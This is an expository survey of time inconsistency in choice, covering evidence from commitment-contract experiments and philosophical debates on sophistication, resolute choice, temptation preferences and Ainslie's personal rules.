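Strotz and Laibson both inferred foresight from the fact that people bind themselves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this inference with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer paid no more, so its main appeal should be the pressure to exercise. Even so, 64 per cent chose it when the threshold was 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16.

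But the researchers also offered people $80 if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. Both choices are hard to explain as sensible remedies for the same person's lack of self-control. Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge the value of such offers. They also found little association between taking a contract and actual or perceived inconsistency.

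When the researchers told some members about their past attendance and warned them that people at the gym tended to overestimate their attendance, fewer took the contracts for more visits. This makes sense if greater awareness leads people to expect that they will miss the target and lose the $80. Low demand for commitment can therefore reflect foresight as well as naivety. On average, members had a β of 0.55 and expected a later β of 0.84, so they recognised about a third of their bias, more than in the transcription experiment.

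The contracts did change behavior. Members assigned the $80 reward for 12 visits went 3.5 more times than they otherwise would have. Yet the researchers estimate that those who chose contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average, because many missed the target and others crowded their visits into the last weeks. *When Commitment Fails* describes a similar problem with a savings account for people on low incomes, who set their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too weak to hold them to the plan.

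People may also reject a commitment that would save them money. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, analysed a 2012 experiment with about 4,500 clients of a pawn lender in Mexico City. Under the standard loan, borrowers could repay at any time within 90 days, plus a short grace period, or lose their gold. The structured loan required three monthly payments and charged a fee of 2 per cent on any late payment. Depending on the branch and the day, borrowers received the standard loan, the structured loan or a choice between them.

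Requiring monthly payments cut borrowers' financial costs by 19 per cent and the probability of default by 17.5 per cent. Only 11 per cent chose them voluntarily, compared with an average of 22 per cent across 14 earlier studies of commitments with penalties. Because the experiment had all three arms, DiTraglia and colleagues could estimate that monthly payments would have saved the people who declined them 192 pesos on average, slightly more than the 183 pesos for borrowers as a whole.

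The survey data don't support naive present bias as an explanation for this. Measured present bias did not predict who chose the structured loan. Among those who declined it, the estimated saving was 87 pesos for present-biased borrowers and 202 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Overconfidence fits the data somewhat better. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92 per cent on average, but only 54 per cent of those with the standard loan avoided default. Among those who declined the structured loan, the estimated saving was 216 pesos for borrowers who were certain of recovery and 46 for the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

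The survey measured present bias with hypothetical questions about money, so it may have missed much of the bias. The two explanations also overlap, since someone who wrongly expects to be patient next month will be too confident about repaying. A lower financial cost doesn't prove that borrowers were better off, because they gave up flexibility. The experiment gives strong evidence that people turn down a structure that would save them money, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

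### Random impatience as a rival explanation

So far, every explanation based on β has assumed that a person's selves disagree. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, propose instead that people's impatience varies at random. In their model, a borrower draws a new discount factor each period and makes a plan for every possible draw. For example, the borrower may plan to repay early if patient and late if impatient. Preferences are consistent because a borrower who draws impatience and repays late is doing what the earlier self wanted in that case.

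The borrower may still overestimate their odds of being patient. In the extreme case, they are sure of being patient but always turn out impatient, and the model then coincides with that of a fully naive quasi-hyperbolic chooser. Heidhues and Kőszegi argued in 2010 that naive present bias explains loans that reward early repayment and penalise late repayment. Chatterjee and Garrett derive penalties for early consumption even when borrowers know the odds.

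The two accounts have different implications for policy. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that borrowers consume too early and repay too late, by the standards of a long-run self without present bias. Chatterjee and Garrett find that lenders' contracts often push consumption too far into the future. If borrowers have correct beliefs, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders cannot make borrowers better off.

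Random impatience with correct beliefs is a poor fit for the forecasting experiments. People with correct beliefs should predict their own behavior correctly on average, but participants in both the transcription and gym experiments were too optimistic. Random impatience can explain this optimism if people instead overestimate how patient they will be, so bad forecasts alone can't settle whether people are inconsistent.

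The gym experiment also measured how much people valued incentives to go, which can help. Suppose you expect to go eight times, and someone offers you an extra dollar per visit. If your preferences are consistent, the offer is worth about $8 to you, because you were nearly indifferent about any additional visits it prompts. This holds even if your impatience varies at random and you misjudge the odds. You would pay more than $8 only if you wanted your later selves to go more often than you expect them to. Carrera and colleagues found that participants valued such incentives more than their forecasts implied, by the equivalent of $1.78 to $3.00 for each extra visit. This is evidence that people's present and later selves really do disagree, and that people are at least partly aware of it, provided that their errors in pricing the incentives cancel out on average.

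## Must a rational agent be coherent over time?

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose selves at different times disagree, provided that he takes the disagreement into account. Strotz thought it would be irrational to keep following yesterday's plan only because it was best yesterday. Today's self is right to drop that plan and to try to bind tomorrow's self to a new one.

Strotz was unsure how to judge what is good for a person as a whole when their choices conflict over time. Economists often rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide what they get. Strotz argued that this principle has no meaning in such cases, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", whose interests are as hard to compare as those of different people.

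Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers who care about one another in varying degrees. Each year the oldest brother divides the income from the family estate and then dies, leaving the next oldest in charge. Suppose the current head is fond of the youngest brother and knows that his successor is not. He can precommit by setting up an irrevocable trust for the youngest, or he can give the youngest extra money while he still controls the income. Nobody would call the family irrational because its successive heads have different favorites, and none of them has an obvious right to speak for all.

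Comparing a person over time to a line of brothers is less apt when the person has lasting aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* grants that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no ongoing concerns. The puzzling cases are people who do have such concerns but whose choices serve them badly. A smoker who has wanted to be healthy for twenty years is more like one person failing at a project than several people in succession.

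Strotz also asked whether the law should let a man sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. He noted that the common law refuses to enforce many such contracts, and likened the question to whether voters may vote themselves into a dictatorship. He tentatively suggested allowing commitments that start after a delay of a couple of years, and thought that people could then decide as well as any government. But the self who later has to live under the contract may object just as strongly as if it had started at once. Strotz's rule picks out a self whose judgment he trusted, and he offered it partly for practical reasons. He thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

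### Paying to swap and to swap back

Philosophers often argue that a set of preferences is irrational because it can be exploited. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* describes the usual form of this argument, in which a clever bookie offers trades to a person with the suspect preferences. The bookie knows no more than the person does, but the person accepts trades that are certain to leave them worse off.

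Suppose you can have a prize worth 10 units of utility on day 1 or one worth 15 on day 2, and you value anything later than today at half its utility. On day 0 you hold a ticket for the early prize, and a trader offers to exchange it for the later one for a fee of 1 unit. The later prize is worth 7.5 to you and the early one 5, so if you are naive, you pay. On day 1 the early prize is worth 10 and the later one still 7.5, so you pay another unit to swap back. You now hold the ticket you started with and have paid two fees.

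A sophisticated chooser foresees the second swap and refuses the first. They would accept the first swap if it were binding, and would pay up to 2.5 units for it. A fee of more than 2.5 units for swapping back would have the same effect, because the chooser on day 1 would then keep the later prize.

The trader can therefore profit only if the chooser has conflicting preferences and fails to foresee the conflict. The loss seems to result more from this false belief than from incoherent preferences. It is also limited, because the trader gets only one round trip before needing a new pair of prizes. In the classic "money pump", a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time, so a trader can lead them round the circle repeatedly.

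Even the classic money-pump argument has limits. Hammond notes in *Rationality in Economics* that the victim goes bankrupt only if they remain willing to pay enough for each swap as they get poorer. The argument also covers only choices between two options, so it doesn't explain why preferences should determine choices among three or more.

The sophisticated chooser pays no fees but still ends up with the prize their day-0 self liked less. No trader has exploited them, so anyone who wants to call them irrational needs a standard other than exploitability.

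### Hammond's potential addict

Peter Hammond, an economist, proposed such a standard in 1976, using the example of a person considering an addictive drug. They can abstain or try it, and after trying it they can either stop in time or carry on and become an addict. At the outset, they would most like to try the drug and stop, and they would rather abstain than become an addict. But once they have tried it, they will prefer carrying on to stopping.

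A naive chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, which is the worst outcome by their original ranking. A sophisticated chooser realises they would not stop, and abstains. A precommitted chooser gets the best outcome, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Hammond calls precommitment "lateral thinking" because it adds an option that the original problem did not contain. He notes that the crew were not allowed to hear the singing, so they got only the equivalent of abstaining.

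For Hammond, choice is coherent if the outcome depends only on which outcomes are available, not on how the decision is divided into steps. Someone choosing once and for all at the outset would try the drug and stop. When the same three outcomes are spread over two decisions, the naive chooser ends up addicted and the sophisticated one abstains, so neither is coherent. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, points out that Hammond still counts both as "consistent". Hammond's sense of that word is much weaker and requires only that a person behave at each step as they would if the remaining steps were the whole problem. He calls this requirement almost a tautology.

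To argue that the number of steps should not matter, Hammond draws on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who held that players may equally well make their moves one at a time or give an umpire a complete strategy to carry out. This is plausible for someone whose preferences never change. But Strotz's chooser has no umpire, and handing over a strategy would be precommitment. Requiring the same result with and without an umpire therefore assumes that the problem of dynamic inconsistency has already been solved.

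*Rational choice* defends a similar standard, under which a person's behavior is rational only if no sequence of decisions can lead them to an outcome they would not have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. The argument is that anyone who fails this test could be talked out of their own preferences. But whether the potential addict passes depends on when they make the direct choice. Before trying the drug they would choose to stop in time, and afterwards they would choose addiction. The sophisticated chooser counts as irrational under this test only if the earlier preferences have authority over the later ones, which is the point in dispute.

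Hammond qualifies the charge. He describes the person before and after trying the drug as two different agents playing a game, and accepts that the sophisticated chooser is rational "in a sense". He also doubts that coherence is enough for rationality, since a person could coherently pursue the worst outcome, and suspects that coherence is too demanding to be of much practical use.

Incoherence can arise even when tastes stay the same. In a case adapted from another of Hammond's examples, two people decide together and reject an option only if another available option is better for both.

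| Option | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 |

In a single choice among all four options, they reject C because A is better for both, and D because B is better for both. Now suppose they must first choose between two pairs, A with D or B with C. They take A with D, intending to choose A. But B is now gone, and A is not better than D for Ann, so their rule no longer gives them a reason to reject D. To avoid D, they have to remember that they passed up B and planned to choose A. Hammond worries that there is no natural limit to how far back they must look, since they may also have passed up something better before the example begins.

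### Resolute choice

If plans sometimes have to guide later choices, perhaps they can do so for Strotz's chooser too. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea as resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out without being bound to it, even when the later situation, taken alone, favors departing from it. Lotito applies this to the potential addict, who tries the drug and then stops as planned. In the exchange example, a resolute chooser buys the later ticket on day 0 and refuses to swap back on day 1.

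In *Connections*, a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) presents resolute choice as the solution to a problem that arises for people who do not rank gambles by expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Lotito illustrates the problem with an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. In one version, you get nothing if you draw an orange ball. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, you are in effect choosing between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and you may well prefer the second. Once you have drawn a white ball, you may prefer the certain million, but a resolute chooser still takes the gamble as planned.

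The economist Mark Machina has defended sticking to the plan in such cases because a risk you have already run is "consumed" but still relevant. The 89 per cent chance of getting nothing was part of what you chose, and it can still affect how you value what is left. Strotz's chooser has run no such risk, so Machina's argument gives them no reason to wait for the later prize.

The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires the later self to act against its own preference. As Verbeek (2007) explains, if Odysseus's preferences really change when he hears the Sirens, then under the orthodox theory he should give in, and holding out would be "counter-preferential choice". The philosopher Jon Elster concluded that people in this position should treat their situation like weakness of will and use commitment devices. In defense of resolute choice, *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental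 Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break and then wants to watch another. By their own standards, they seem to do better if they simply stop, without paying for a commitment device.

McClennen replied that the objection assumes what he called separability, the principle that at each step a person should choose as though the remaining decisions were the whole problem. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, quotes his remark that under this assumption "the notion of a commitment to a plan has no meaning". Someone who prefers the early prize when considering the two prizes alone may still prefer to wait if a plan they have adopted gives them a reason to. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen argues that Hammond's framework is closely related to one that includes separability.

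That reply makes room for plans to count, but it doesn't show that they do. Some people simply like keeping to their plans, but McClennen thought it ad hoc to rest the case on a taste that others may lack. He argued instead that resolution can be better for the later self as well as the earlier one. In the single exchange it is not, since the self on day 1 gives up something worth 10 for something worth 7.5. But suppose the same choice comes up once a week, and two more are still to come after today's. By the weights of the self who faces today's temptation, the possibilities are worth:

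- 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 for taking the early prize every time;
- 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5 for waiting every time;
- 10 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 25 for taking the early prize today and waiting on the other two occasions.

Even the tempted self would rather wait every time than give in every time, but it would most like to give in today and have later selves wait. The benefit of always waiting explains why the selves would welcome a rule, but it does not explain why today's self should obey it. If the selves all know which choice is the last, the self who faces it has nothing to gain from the rule.

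Andreou surveys other defenses in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, and so never to weigh the contrary preference. Others assess ways of deliberating rather than single acts. They argue that if a habit of sticking to plans serves you well, it can be rational to act on it even when you would prefer to do something else. This argument faces the same difficulty as the weekly example, because the best habit might be one that allows an exception today.

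Resolute choosers should be recognisable by their behavior. They keep to plans without paying for bonds, but they would take the early prize if they faced the same choice on day 1 without a plan. Strotz's sophisticated chooser would take it with or without a plan.

### One chooser with costly temptations

McClennen accepts that preferences shift and asks whether a plan could outweigh the shift. Gul and Pesendorfer question whether there are conflicting selves at all. They start from a person's choices among menus, the sets of options from which the person will choose later. In the exchange example, a sophisticated chooser on day 0 values a menu with only the later prize at 7.5 and a menu with only the early prize at 5. The chooser also values a menu with both prizes at 5, because they know they will take the early one.

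Gul and Pesendorfer's key axiom is that combining two menus produces a menu exactly as good as one of them. For an ordinary chooser, the combined menu is as good as the better of the two, but for Strotz's sophisticated chooser it may be only as good as the worse one. An observer can therefore infer from a person's choices among menus what that person expects to do later.

These choices need not come from two selves. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that the person has a single ranking that stays the same at every date. Applied to the two prizes, it would run as follows, from best to worst:

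1. getting the later prize when the early one is not on offer;
2. taking the early prize when both are on offer;
3. waiting for the later prize when both are on offer.

On day 0 the person removes the early prize from the menu if they can. If it is still there on day 1, they take it, because resisting would take too much self-control. Both choices follow from the same ranking, so commitment makes the person better off at every date. One can therefore tell whether a policy helps them by asking whether they would vote for it when it is introduced. This test doesn't work in Strotz's account, which treats a person over time as an infinity of individuals, because those individuals can disagree.

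But Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that both interpretations fit the same behavior, so the clearer verdict comes from the interpretation rather than the evidence. Accepting that interpretation means believing that a person who eagerly takes the early prize on day 1 is worse off because the prize was available.

The two accounts make different predictions if people can resist temptation but only with effort, as in the model of self-control that Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001. Suppose that salad is worth $10 to you, cake is worth $4, and the effort of resisting cake when it is on the menu lowers the value of your meal by $3. Salad alone is then worth $10, and salad with cake on the menu is worth $7. You would choose the salad either way, but you would pay up to $3 to have the cake taken off the menu. Strotz's sophisticated chooser would pay nothing to remove an option that they were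 not going to choose. Observing a person who pays to avoid a temptation that they reliably resist would therefore distinguish the two accounts. The person must resist reliably, because someone who might give in would have a reason to pay on Strotz's account as well.

A test of this kind can count against Strotz, but it can't show that he was right and Gul and Pesendorfer were wrong. They prove that self-control preferences can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory. For example, if resisting the cake would lower your utility by more than 6, you eat it, and the menu with both is worth 4, the same as cake alone. You then behave just like Strotz's chooser.

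### Today's choice as a precedent

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, finds all these accounts incomplete. Strotz's chooser can act only before the temptation arrives. Ainslie reads McClennen's 1990 proposal as a refusal to reconsider, which cannot explain people who face a temptation, reconsider and still turn it down. He also objects that Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control draws on a fund of motivation separate from the motives people weigh when they choose.

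Ainslie proposes that people control themselves through personal rules, which make today's choice a precedent for a whole series. In the weekly example, when you are tempted, you would most like to give in today and wait on the other two occasions, which is worth 25. But if giving in today leads you to expect that you will give in next time, you can no longer count on that outcome. You then choose between 22.5 for waiting every time and 20 for giving in every time, so you wait. Ainslie compares this to countries avoiding nuclear weapons for fear that their use would become general. When an earlier self breaks the rule, later selves lose confidence that it will hold, and with it their own reason to resist, but they aren't punishing the earlier self.

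A thought experiment by Ainslie and John Monterosso isolates this effect. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette she craves, because refusing won't help her quit. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she still has no reason to refuse, because one cigarette would be harmless. Abstaining seems worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt.

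Personal rules are vulnerable to exceptions. An alcoholic may decide that a drink on New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then that one on a birthday doesn't either. Ainslie thinks rules work best when there is a bright line, such as the one between some drinking and none. He cites findings that about half of alcoholics manage to quit, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters, who cannot give up food altogether, lose weight long term. The contrast fits his theory, but alcohol and food differ in many other ways.

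Experiments provide more direct evidence. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello gave students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they made them one at a time. A third group also chose one at a time, but the experimenters told them that their current choice was the best indication of their future choices. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. Rats also waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice covered three trials.

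The rat results show that bundling choices together can increase patience without the influence of culture or hints from the experimenter, but not that a single choice can work as a precedent. The evidence for precedent comes from the third group of students, who may have taken the instruction as advice to be patient.

Ainslie argues that bundling supports a true hyperbola over quasi-hyperbolic weights, because a hyperbola gives distant rewards more weight. He imagines rewards of 10 units arriving every ten periods, starting ten periods from now. With k = 0.9 in the hyperbola 1/(1 + k × delay), the first reward is worth 1.0 now, four rewards are worth 2.15 and ten are worth 3.08. With an exponential that also values the first reward at 1.0, four or ten rewards are worth only 1.11. But this exponential cuts the weight by about a fifth each period, whereas Laibson assumed a δ close to 1. The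 weekly example, which uses β = ½ and δ = 1, shows that bundling can work with such weights. Greater patience in bundled choices is therefore no evidence against Laibson's version of Strotz's theory.

The instruction to the third group is a better test because it changed neither the options nor their dates, and it bound nobody. It should make no difference to a sophisticated chooser who believes that later selves will act the same way whatever happens today. An economist could still include the precedent in the game between selves by letting later selves respond to what earlier ones did. If the game has no known last choice, such a rule can be an equilibrium, and Ainslie's personal rules would then explain how people settle on one equilibrium among many. Ainslie accepts that this makes behavior harder to predict. Two people with the same discount function and the same options may choose differently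 on New Year's Eve because only one of them thinks the drink would break the rule.
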